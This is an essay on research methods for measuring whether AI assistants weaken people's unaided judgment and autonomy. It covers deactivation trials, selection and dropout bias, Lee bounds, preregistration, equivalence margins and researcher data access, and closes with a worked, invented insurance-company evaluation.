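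Even the 75.6% doesn't measure lost autonomy, because it is a self-report, everyone in the trial talked to an AI, and some people would have called the doctor or updated their CV anyway. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) avoids these problems by observing a real decision. Its 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did on average. This is reassuring about one choice with money at stake, but the chatbot could have led some people to give more and others to give less.

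### Why stopping isn't the reverse of starting

A deactivation study may find that people become less lonely when they stop using AI. To conclude from this that starting made people lonelier, one must assume that the effect reverses as quickly as it arose and that the people who stop resemble those who start.

The woman who gave up budgeting scored 60 for unaided planning at first and 50 two years later. If researchers took her assistant away for two weeks, her score might recover to 51, and they would conclude that AI had lowered it by one point. During those weeks she might also miss a bill because she no longer had a system for remembering it. The study would then overstate how useful the assistant was, because two years earlier she had a system and didn't need the help.

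Bonabi and colleagues reverse the effect in this way when they describe a 6.4% fall in output during the ban as a 6.4% gain from access. The assumption that the two are equal may be roughly right here, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and few developers can have forgotten how to work without it, but it would be much less safe today.

Trials that introduce AI, by contrast, only show what happens to newcomers, who are still learning what the assistant is good for and haven't yet changed their routines around it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed a larger fall in loneliness when they stopped. This could mean that the effects of AI build up over time, or that early adopters already differed from later ones.

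### Why weeks can't stand for years

Suppose using an assistant reduces people's unaided skill by 0.02 standard deviations every month. A four-week trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that. The loss would reach 0.48 standard deviations, which is large, if it continued at the same rate for two years, but only 0.06 if it stopped after three months. The first month would look identical in both cases. A novelty effect could also lead researchers to overstate the lasting effect, if a loss or gain appears at once and then fades within months.

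*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. This is evidence that a gap can last. But because the experiment delayed the test rather than extending the period of AI use, it can't show how large the gap would become if people studied that way for an entire degree.

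A company or university could hand out AI subscriptions by lottery for a year and test everyone without AI every few months. The control group would gradually buy its own subscriptions, turning the study into an encouragement design that needs more people. The assistants would also change during the year, so the result would reflect a year of changing AI, which is useful to know but hard to attribute to any particular model.

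### Effects on other people

All these calculations assume that one person's AI use doesn't affect anyone else's results, but it often will. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study took their questions to friends and coworkers, and the study didn't measure whether those people enjoyed the company or lost working time. If some of the coworkers were using AI themselves, participants may have been getting its answers second-hand.

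Such effects can even make a harm look like a gain. If half the pupils in a class, chosen at random, get an assistant and afterwards score 0.20 standard deviations higher than the rest, the assistant seems to have helped them. But perhaps the class used to work through homework together, and the pupils with an assistant stopped turning up. If their own scores stayed the same while their classmates' fell by 0.20, the gap would be the same.

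Researchers could test whether assistants affect pupils who don't have one by varying how many of their classmates do. They could randomly give assistants to none of the pupils in some classes, a quarter in others and three-quarters in the rest, then compare pupils without an assistant across the three kinds of class. If those pupils did worse where more of their classmates had one, the difference would be a spillover. Such a study needs many classes, because outcomes for pupils in the same class are not independent.

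Effects on norms are harder to detect. If most of an office starts answering emails within minutes because AI writes the drafts, colleagues without AI may feel they have to keep up and stop taking an evening to think before replying. Both groups work under the new norm, so comparing them would miss it. Randomising whole offices would capture a norm that stays inside one office, but not one that spreads through a profession. Italy's ban covered a whole country, but open-source developers work across borders, so some of the French and Portuguese developers in the control group may have been waiting for Italian colleagues.

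A group can also change in ways that individual scores don't measure. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists experiments that measure whether AI makes people's economic choices or stories more alike. If a thousand people each get slightly better advice from the same assistant, their average judgment may improve. But when the assistant is wrong, they may all make the same mistake, and fewer will have a different opinion to offer.

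## Accounting for who takes part and who drops out

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for their deactivation experiment, but only 2,895 were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Of the 625 who took part, 500 completed the survey at the end of the two weeks and 442 answered the follow-up two weeks later. Random assignment couldn't ensure that the 625 resembled the others who were screened, or that the two groups stayed similar once people began to leave.

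Most studies of AI lose people at several such points, and each loss can bias the answer.

| Stage | What may happen | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI | People who are good with computers start first | Users look more capable than non-users, even if AI has done nothing |
| Using it heavily | People who are struggling turn to AI more | Heavy users look less capable, even if AI has done nothing |
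| Volunteering | The people who depend on AI most refuse to give it up | A deactivation study misses the largest effects |
| Giving feedback | People keep embarrassing conversations to themselves | Severe dependence looks rarer than it is |
| Obeying the assignment | People who can't manage without AI break the rules | The groups become more alike, so any effect looks smaller |
| Finishing | People who find unaided work hardest leave before the AI-off test | If more of them leave the AI group, a loss of skill looks smaller |

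Some of these biases could be in the opposite direction. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), for example, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and 237 of them donated their chat histories. The donors may have had less to hide than the others, or they may have been unusually attached to their companions and happy to show them off. The researchers corrected statistically for who donated, but such a correction depends on what they knew about the people who didn't.

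It is safer to compare everyone in the group they were assigned to, as in the Illinois wellness trial, than to leave out people who broke the rules, though the effect will look smaller. If Zhao and colleagues had left those people out, they would have compared people who managed two weeks without AI with people who managed one day. The first group would probably have had more self-control or less need for AI, so stopping would have looked better for people than it is.

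### When the difficulty came first

Suppose that half the students on a course are confident and average 55 on an unaided test, and the other half are unconfident and average 45. Over the year, 30% of the confident students and 60% of the unconfident ones become heavy users of AI, which changes nobody's score. The heavy users will average

$$\frac{0.3 \times 55 + 0.6 \times 45}{0.3 + 0.6} \approx 48.3$$

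and the other students 51.4. A survey would find heavy users three points behind, although the AI did nothing to them. If doing badly is itself what drives people to use AI, this is called reverse causation.

Students' confidence before they got the AI tutor may partly explain why heavier users in the course on mathematical proof did worse in the next exam. Chen and colleagues measured confidence before anyone had the tutor, and the less confident students later sent it more messages. Each point lower in confidence was associated with 0.62 fewer exam points through heavier chatbot use.

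Confidence can also work in the opposite direction. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) reports that students who were more confident with computers used generative AI more, and that heavier use was associated with less self-reported critical thinking. A researcher who adjusts for confidence without asking what people are confident about could make the bias worse.

Following people over time helps to show whether depression or anxiety comes before dependence on AI or after it. For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice in 2022, about half a year apart. They used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether each of two things predicts later change in the other. Adolescents who were more depressed in spring tended to become more dependent on AI by autumn (a standardised effect of 0.10), while dependence in spring hardly predicted later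 depression (0.02, which could easily be chance). The results for anxiety were similar. But trouble at home could have caused both the depression and the later dependence, and in 2022 "AI" probably meant a voice assistant to many of these adolescents.

More recent evidence is mixed. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use did predict more loneliness. Influence could run in both directions, since lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions.

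These two studies measured mood and loneliness, so their findings may not apply to judgment. A similar study of judgment would have to test people without AI help before they became heavy users and again afterwards.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. That August, it started a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed this. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI.

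By February 2026, METR had concluded that this design no longer gave a reliable answer. Developers knew about the draw when they chose which tasks to submit, and many didn't want to risk having to work without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because losing the draw would be painful. Others stayed out of the experiment. Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier, making AI look less useful.

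METR therefore thinks its estimates of time saved (18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones) are probably lower bounds, but it can't say how far they fall below the true savings. To show how much might be missing, an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), fills in the missing tasks and developers using assumptions chosen to favour large savings. This raises the overall saving from about 6% to 20%.

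Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had set an AI agent to work on it and done something else while they waited.

METR is considering several new designs. A shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. If researchers set the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the experiment would no longer measure the work developers would have chosen. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody would have a reason to hold back tasks, but more developers would probably refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. A study of personal decisions that allowed AI only on randomly chosen days would have a similar problem, because people could save a difficult email for a day with AI.

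As AI spreads, the people who still don't use it also become less typical. Suppose that one person in twenty refuses to use AI on principle, and that these people score 0.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else on a test of judgment, as they always have. When half the population uses AI, the refusers are a tenth of the non-users, so non-users average 0.05 standard deviations higher than users. Once everyone but the refusers uses AI, the gap is 0.5. The gap has grown tenfold without AI changing anyone's judgment, so a researcher who tracked it every year might report that AI was doing more and more damage.

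### How far dropout could move a result

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. If people who lost interest in chatbots also lost interest in the survey, the true share who stopped was higher. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction is most convincing when researchers know of something that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

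In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, the economist Lee (2008) studied whether Job Corps, a US training programme for poor young people, raised hourly wages. People without jobs had no wages to measure. Lee looked for a factor that predicted who had a job but did not affect pay, but everything that predicted employment, such as education or a criminal record, could also affect pay. He therefore calculated the lowest and highest effects that were compatible with the missing data.

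Suppose that 90% of the people with an AI assistant finish a study and 70% of the control group do. Lee's method has three steps:

1. Divide the difference in completion by the higher rate: (90 − 70) / 90 ≈ 22%.
2. Remove the top 22% of scores from the fuller group and compare the groups again. This gives the lowest estimate.
3. Put those scores back, remove the bottom 22% instead and compare again. This gives the highest.

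The reasoning is that, for every 90 people who finished with the assistant, 70 would have finished in either group and 20 finished only because they had it. Nobody can tell which 20 these were, so the method considers the two extremes, in which they were the best or the worst scorers. If scores follow a normal distribution, removing a share *p* from one end moves the average by

$$\frac{\phi(z)}{1-p} = \frac{0.298}{0.778} \approx 0.38 \text{ standard deviations}$$

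where *z* is the cut-off, here 0.76 standard deviations from the average, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at that point. An observed effect of 0.20 could therefore be anything from −0.18 to 0.58, before allowing for ordinary sampling error.

The range depends on the difference between the two completion rates, not on how many people are missing in total. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, 54% of people had no wage to measure, but the share was almost the same in both groups, so Lee could put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%.

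Such precision depends on two assumptions, random assignment and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that having an assistant can keep some people in the study or drive some away, but not both. That could easily be false, since an assistant might make the practice sessions more pleasant for some people and bore others. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that monotonicity fails even for Job Corps, and offers a version that requires it only among people with similar characteristics.

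Without monotonicity, researchers have to trim both groups. In the example, as few as 60% of people might finish regardless of which group they were in, and the possible shift grows from 0.38 to about 0.81. If the two completion rates add up to less than 100%, there may be nobody who would finish in both groups, and the method can't set any limits.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds apply only to people who would finish whichever group they were assigned to. If the most dependent users would always drop out of an AI-off test, the bounds don't cover them.

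*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used the method in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. Pairs were asked to write a plan with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Half could work however they liked, and the other half had to talk the plan through on a call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs, of which 93 in the first group and 71 in the second produced a document. The second group's documents scored 4.96 points lower out of 22, and the bounds ran from −7.01 to −3.34, so uneven dropout alone can't explain the difference. In a later task that people did alone, those trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" scored slightly higher, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the training could have raised or lowered scores.

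The experiment also had one group work in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a flaw that trimming couldn't correct. Farach and colleagues also treated failure to produce a document as a result in its own right, because a procedure that stops people from finishing has a drawback. Similarly, if people who had used an assistant for a year dropped out of an unaided test more often than a control group did, researchers should report that as a finding.

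The next table applies the normal-distribution formula to the deactivation experiment and to the Army's evaluation. The last three columns are in standard deviations.

| Study | Stayed, fuller group | Stayed, other group | Share to trim | Possible shift | Reported effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, loneliness | 85.9% | 74.3% | 14% | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
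| Lester and colleagues, emotional fitness | 55.5% | 35.3% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.10 | −0.49 to 0.69 |

Zhao and colleagues' estimate combines several surveys and adjusts for starting scores, so the range is only a rough guide. They got similar results when they also adjusted for people's differing chances of finishing. This adjustment accounts only for differences they measured, so people who stopped answering because they became lonelier during the study could still have affected the result.

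### The Army's reply

The Army's range extends nearly six times the reported effect on each side, and even that understates the uncertainty. The Army didn't assign trainers at random. Its two retention rates also add up to only 90.8%, so the effect can't be bounded without assuming monotonicity.

The extremes are hard to believe, though, because Lester and colleagues found no significant difference in October scores between soldiers who left and soldiers who stayed. That comparison included about 20,000 soldiers, so a large difference would probably have shown up. For the true effect to be −0.49, the roughly 2,450 extra soldiers who stayed in the training group would all have to be its top scorers in April, and most of them would presumably have scored well in October too.

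Trimming separately within groups of soldiers who had the same October score can also narrow the range. If October and April scores correlated at 0.7 (an assumption), this would reduce the possible shift from 0.59 to about 0.42, which is still four times the reported effect.

A much smaller difference would be enough to remove the effect. The extra soldiers made up 36% of those who stayed in the training group. If they averaged 0.28 standard deviations more in April than the others who stayed, they would have raised the group's average by

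$$0.36 \times 0.28 \approx 0.10$$

which is the whole reported effect. That is under 4 points out of 100. Soldiers who had equal scores in October could have drifted that far apart over six months of deployments, injuries and changes of post, and a comparison of October scores couldn't reveal it.

### Keeping people in the study

Enrolling people before they adopt AI gives researchers a starting score for each person, so they can check whether future heavy users already scored lower. It is nearly too late to do this with university students, but about half of US adults still don't use chatbots, and researchers can always enrol people before a new kind of assistant comes out. However, many of those enrolled will never become heavy users. If one in ten does, a study must enrol 2,000 people to end up with 200 heavy users. Starting scores also can't account for later events, such as a divorce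 or a new job, that change both how much someone uses AI and how well they think.

Researchers can pay people to come back. Zhao and colleagues gave their control group a one-day break partly to prevent uneven dropout, yet 26% of that group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group's much larger bonus for obeying the rules may have kept its members interested. A generous payment for the last survey, equal in both groups, might have kept more of the control group. Researchers could also vary the payment at random to get the factor that a Heckman correction needs, since the amount affects whether people return but should have little effect on their judgment.

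If many people still leave, researchers can choose some of the dropouts at random and try hard to reach them. In the example with 70% completion, testing 200 of the dropouts would estimate their average to within about 0.14 standard deviations. Because dropouts are 30% of the group, the uncertainty in the whole group's average would be about 0.04, compared with 0.38 from trimming. But this works only if researchers reach nearly all of the 200, and the people hardest to find may differ most from the rest.

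Probability samples address the earlier question of who gets invited. Researchers draw names from a list that covers the whole population, so that everyone has a known chance of being invited. The study by Zhao and colleagues and *The Rise of AI Companions* instead recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and its members may be unusually comfortable with computers. A probability sample avoids this problem, but people can still decline, and those who would never give up AI for two weeks will decline however they are recruited.

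Existing records can replace some follow-up surveys. Chen and colleagues took exam marks from the university, so students didn't have to do anything extra to stay in the study. They had third-midterm marks for 148 of the 155 students who agreed to take part, but those 155 were only about half of the 308 students on the course. Records are also limited to what institutions already measure, and institutions don't routinely record whether people make up their own minds.

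The most direct way to keep a comparison group is to withhold a new tool from some people for a time. This group is called a holdout. The Job Corps evaluation barred 5,977 randomly chosen applicants from the programme for three years. An AI company could withhold a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a random 5% of its users. This would show the effect of that feature, but not of AI assistants in general. It would also be hard to justify for long if the feature proved very useful. The users who wanted the feature most might switch to another company's assistant and drop out of the data.

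## Setting the rules before the results are known

Suppose a company withholds a new feature from a random 5% of its users and keeps nearly all of them in the study. It can still choose which results to announce after seeing them. If users' unaided judgment got worse but their satisfaction rose, the company can announce only the rise in satisfaction. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers put a dated plan in a public registry before they see any results, so readers can compare the plan with what was reported.

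A plan for a study of autonomy should specify in advance the main outcome, the smallest effect that would matter, the analysis, the harms to look for and the sentence the researchers will publish for each possible result. A plan can't make a bad measure valid. If the Army had registered its questionnaire in 2009, it would still have learned only how soldiers described themselves.

### One main outcome

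When an assistant has no effect, a test at the 5% level still finds one by chance one time in twenty. If researchers test 19 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

The Army's evaluators tested 19 scales and subscales. Eight favoured the training, which is too many to explain by this kind of luck alone, but with that many tests the evaluators would probably have had something to report even if the training had done nothing. Real outcomes also overlap, which lowers the chance of getting any false positive, but when one does occur, related outcomes tend to show false positives too, and these look like confirmation.

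Researchers can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 19 outcomes, each would have to reach 0.26%, and the study would need nearly 90% more people to keep the same power. Naming one main outcome avoids the need for a larger sample and leaves the others as leads for later research. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, for example, loneliness fell with a *p*-value of 0.03. That result meets the 5% threshold if loneliness was the main outcome, but if it was one of six equally important outcomes, the threshold would be 0.008 and the result would miss it.

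Researchers also need to choose their analysis before they see the results. Three ways of handling dropouts, two ways of scoring the test and two ways of treating people who broke the rules make twelve possible analyses of a single outcome. Researchers who check their data five times as it comes in, and stop as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, raise their false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) point out that journals publish significant results more readily than others. This gives researchers an incentive to find such results even without company funding.

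Plans also have to allow for surprises. A company may replace its model halfway through a study or, as METR found, so many people may refuse to work without AI that the study design no longer works. Researchers can decide beforehand how they will respond to such events, and report any other change as a departure from the plan.

Researchers should keep a separate short list of possible harms, such as new staff never learning the job or people no longer admitting that they don't know something. A strict correction for multiple comparisons suits claims of benefit better than searches for harm, because it makes real harms easier to miss. Researchers could accept weaker evidence of a harm if they commit to a second study before calling it established. If they use a language model to search conversations for harm, they should let it answer "nothing notable". In the appendix to its pilot of outside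 research, Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise find a problem, however small, in every conversation.

### When "no effect found" means no effect

If an AI-off test shows no significant difference, there may be no difference large enough to matter, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Somebody will report such a result as showing that the assistant is harmless, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

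No study can show that an effect is exactly zero. Equivalence testing, for which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a guide for psychologists, asks instead whether the effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, say 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the true effect could be above 0.10 and, separately, whether it could be below −0.10. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.)

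An estimate of 0.03 with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.10 just meets a margin of 0.10. An interval that narrow requires about 1,100 people in each group. With 100 in each group, the same estimate would have an interval from −0.20 to 0.26. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study rules out an effect large enough to matter.

Researchers can write the sentence for each kind of result before they have any data:

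| 90% interval, with a margin of 0.10 | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| −0.22 to −0.12 | The assistant reduced unaided judgment by enough to matter. |
| −0.16 to −0.04 | The assistant reduced unaided judgment, perhaps by enough to matter. |
| −0.06 to −0.01 | The assistant reduced unaided judgment, but by too little to matter. |
| −0.04 to 0.10 | Any effect on unaided judgment is too small to matter. |
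| −0.20 to 0.26 | This study can't tell whether the assistant affected unaided judgment. |
| 0.12 to 0.22 | The assistant improved unaided judgment by enough to matter. |

The conclusion then depends on the margin. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* used a margin of 0.22 in a trial with players of competitive video games. The estimated effect on positive feelings was 0.08, with a 90% interval from −0.01 to 0.17, so the researchers could rule out any effect large enough to interest them. With a margin of 0.10, the same data would have been inconclusive because the interval extends beyond 0.10.

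Doctors sometimes set a margin by asking patients. On a 100-millimetre scale of back pain, a change of 9 millimetres counts as the smallest that matters, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better", according to *Making 'null effects' informative*. This method won't work as well for judgment, because people are poor at noticing changes in their own judgment. Researchers could instead run a pilot to see how far test scores fall before people begin to miss serious mistakes.

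Any margin is partly a matter of opinion, which Tomek and colleagues don't consider a flaw as long as researchers state and defend it. But researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. In the Turkish school trial, the 90% interval for GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores would run from roughly −0.09 to 0.07, so anyone who proposes a margin of 0.10 today already knows that the interval fits inside it.

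### Multiplying by a million

A company could fairly say that a loss of 0.03 standard deviations is too small to matter to any one user, but a critic could reply that the loss adds up across the company's hundred million users.

Harms and colleagues argued that a small benefit can matter when it reaches many people, in their case a slight reduction in each soldier's odds of a diagnosis across an Army of over one million. The Institute of Medicine, however, thought the gains in questionnaire scores were too small to be meaningful. Anthropic made the same argument about harm when it summarised the study by Sharma and colleagues, saying that so many people use AI, so often, that even a very low rate affects a lot of them.

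The argument is sound when the effect is real and the outcome matters. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the example of aspirin, whose correlation with heart attacks is only about 0.03. Aspirin can still be worth taking because it is cheap and heart attacks kill people. If resilience training really prevented three diagnoses per thousand soldiers, it would prevent 3,000 in an Army of a million, which few people would call trivial.

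But multiplying the effect by a million also multiplies the uncertainty. The Army's direct estimate of the effect on mental health diagnoses was compatible with odds anywhere from a third lower to a fifth higher. With the comparison group's rate of 5.1% as the baseline, that range runs from about 16,000 fewer diagnoses per million soldiers to 9,000 more.

A small bias in the classifier also produces many errors when it is applied to millions of conversations. At the raw rate of 1 in 1,300 that Sharma and colleagues reported, the classifier would flag about 7,700 of every ten million conversations for severe reality distortion potential. If its specificity were 99.95%, about 5,000 of those flags would be wrong, leaving about 2,700 correct.

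Testing more people reduces chance error but not bias. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* describes how very large samples produce tiny *p*-values for trivial and spurious effects. Primbs and colleagues add that nearly everything in a large psychological dataset correlates with everything else, in some fields perhaps by as much as 0.10. Between two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.10 is a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations. A survey of a million people could therefore show very precisely that heavy AI users score 0.20 standard deviations lower on judgment, without giving any reason to think AI caused the difference.

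An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread across users. Primbs and colleagues mention bulletproof vests, which make a large difference to people who get shot and almost none to the average person. An average loss of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that one user in fifty lost a full standard deviation, which would be serious, or that everyone lost 0.02, which would be harmless. Counting the people who score below a threshold can make the harmless case look like the serious one. If everyone's score dropped by only 0.02, about 1,100 more people per million would score at least two standard deviations below the old average.

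Small effects may also build up. The result of one turn at bat in baseball has a correlation of just 0.056 with a player's season average, but a season has hundreds of turns. Someone who asks an assistant twenty questions a day similarly gives a small effect many chances to build up. But people also adapt, and Primbs and colleagues want evidence of accumulation, or at least a testable argument for it. AI-off tests after three, six and twelve months would provide some of that evidence.

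### Who should run the evaluation

The company that makes an assistant holds the records, can randomly assign features to users and has the most to lose from an unfavorable result. Social media research is a discouraging precedent. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. Research with ties was also less likely to focus on the impact of platform-scale features. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, because companies may share data on some questions and not on others, which would be enough to shape what the public learns.

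Outsiders also have interests. Academics need publishable findings, campaigners need alarming ones, and a rival company would benefit from either. But their more immediate problem is access, which they can seek in several ways as of late 2026.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users to assess the risks they create and to share data with researchers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Its new duties start in January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data. Those who meet certain criteria can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. For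 any other data, they must pass a vetting process, and they may use the data only to study "systemic risks" or what companies do about them. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, 2025).

Researchers would need the vetted route to study private conversations, and the law may not cover them. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a breakup text, for example, may not be using the search function. Researchers would also have to present loss of autonomy as a systemic risk, perhaps under mental well-being or the protection of minors.

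The route is also slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a 16 September lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that regulators had not yet approved any requests for non-public data. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries, but the group may have applied without having received anything yet. Applicants need a data protection plan, must be free from commercial interests, and have to guess what data a company holds. While the EU was drafting the rules, researchers asked for the results of companies' own A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a product. These results could be more useful for a study of autonomy than even a large set of transcripts.

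Voluntary access has moved faster, but companies set the terms. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and paid for the analysis. It could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but couldn't block a finding because it was unwelcome. The Stanford group found that people were delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations, and that in nearly three-quarters they set the direction while Claude assisted. These findings are useful for understanding delegation, but they can't show whether anyone's judgment changed.

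The outside groups saw only summaries of grouped conversations, and the data excluded business customers. Each study drew a fresh sample, so nobody could follow the same users over time. The groups also had to settle their questions in advance using WildChat, a public collection of chats, while Anthropic's own staff can revise theirs for weeks. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected this problem. Fixing the questions early is therefore safe only after a pilot on data similar to the data being studied.

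Government institutes also have agreements with AI companies. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind agreed on "shared access to data and ideas" (AISI, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). Their joint topics include AI that acts against people's well-being even when it follows instructions correctly (Google DeepMind, 2025). In May 2026, AISI added a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. The shared data and the resilience research may not include users' conversations.

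Researchers can also collect conversations directly from users. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the journalist Eileen Guo describes the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations that 5,000 people agreed to share. Unlike any company's own report, it covers 52 models, but its data ends in 2025 and comes from seven older collections. Fang (2026) warns in *AI-Wrapped* that people may hesitate to share their chats even with a tool that keeps none of the data, partly because they fear judgment.

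A sensible arrangement would have the company run the lottery and hand over the coded records, while an outside team writes the plan and does the analysis. A critic of the company and one of its own scientists could both sign the table of sentences before the study starts. Either could still complain about the result, but neither could accuse the other side of changing the criteria after seeing it.

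### An invented evaluation

An insurance company wants to give an AI assistant to its 20,000 employees, who work in 400 offices and mostly decide claims. Half the offices, chosen by lottery, get it in January, and the rest get it a year later. A university team tests ten randomly chosen people per office before the first offices get access and again just before the second half do. The team expects 80% of these 4,000 people to complete both tests.

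The team uses four measures:

- **Delayed AI-off test.** A week after losing the assistant, people read ten claims and say which to pay, which to refuse and which need more information. This is the main outcome.
- **Advice test.** They judge more claims with an assistant that is mostly right but makes a few planted errors. The score counts both the errors they reject and the good advice they accept.
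- **Questionnaire.** They say how far their decisions at work feel like their own.
- **Conversation records.** Software sorts the chats by whether people hand over the drafting or the decision itself.

The employer never sees anyone's answers or chats, since staff who feared for their jobs would behave differently. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) shows that chats can be studied this privately. Its researchers analysed workplace conversations with Microsoft's Copilot without reading any, and extracted only anonymous totals.

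The margin is 0.10 standard deviations. A result is "worse" or "better" if the whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin in that direction, and "same" if the whole interval lies within the margin. If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.7, and scores within the same office correlate at 0.01, the interval will extend about 0.04 on either side of the estimate. The team would then have a 97% chance of getting "same" if the assistant had no effect.

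| AI-off test | Advice test | Questionnaire | Conversation records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Any | Any | Erosion |
| Worse | Same or better | Any | Any | Erosion of unaided judgment, though staff can still supervise the assistant |
| Same | Same or better | Worse | Any | Erosion of felt autonomy only |
| Same | Same or better | Same or better | Staff hand over drafting | Harmless offloading |
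| Same | Same or better | Same or better | Staff increasingly hand over decisions | No verdict; test again in a year |
| Same | Worse | Any | Any | No verdict; staff may have stopped thinking, or may have good reason to trust the assistant |
| Better | Same or better | Same or better | Any | Gain |
| Any other combination | | | | No verdict |

The records exist only for offices that have the assistant, so they can't show that the assistant caused anything. They matter in the two rows where people have kept their ability but may no longer use it. The team also commits to "no verdict" if completion rates in the two groups differ by more than two percentage points, because the missing people could then shift the result by over 0.06.

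Suppose the AI-off score is 0.03 lower in the group with the assistant, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.01. The advice test and questionnaire results are the same in both groups, and the records show that staff delegated letters and summaries to the assistant but decided claims themselves. The verdict is harmless offloading. Staff may well have become slower at writing standard letters, but the company agreed beforehand that it didn't need them to do that unaided.

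The company had listed harm to new hires as a possibility, because they might never learn to judge a claim. They make up a tenth of the staff, so only about 320 of them finished the tests. New hires with the assistant scored 0.20 lower on the AI-off tests, with an interval from about −0.33 to −0.07 for the difference. The company must therefore publish a second sentence beside the first, saying that the assistant reduced new hires' unaided judgment, perhaps by enough to matter. Halving the width of that interval would require about 1,280 new hires to finish the tests, and the company has 2,000.
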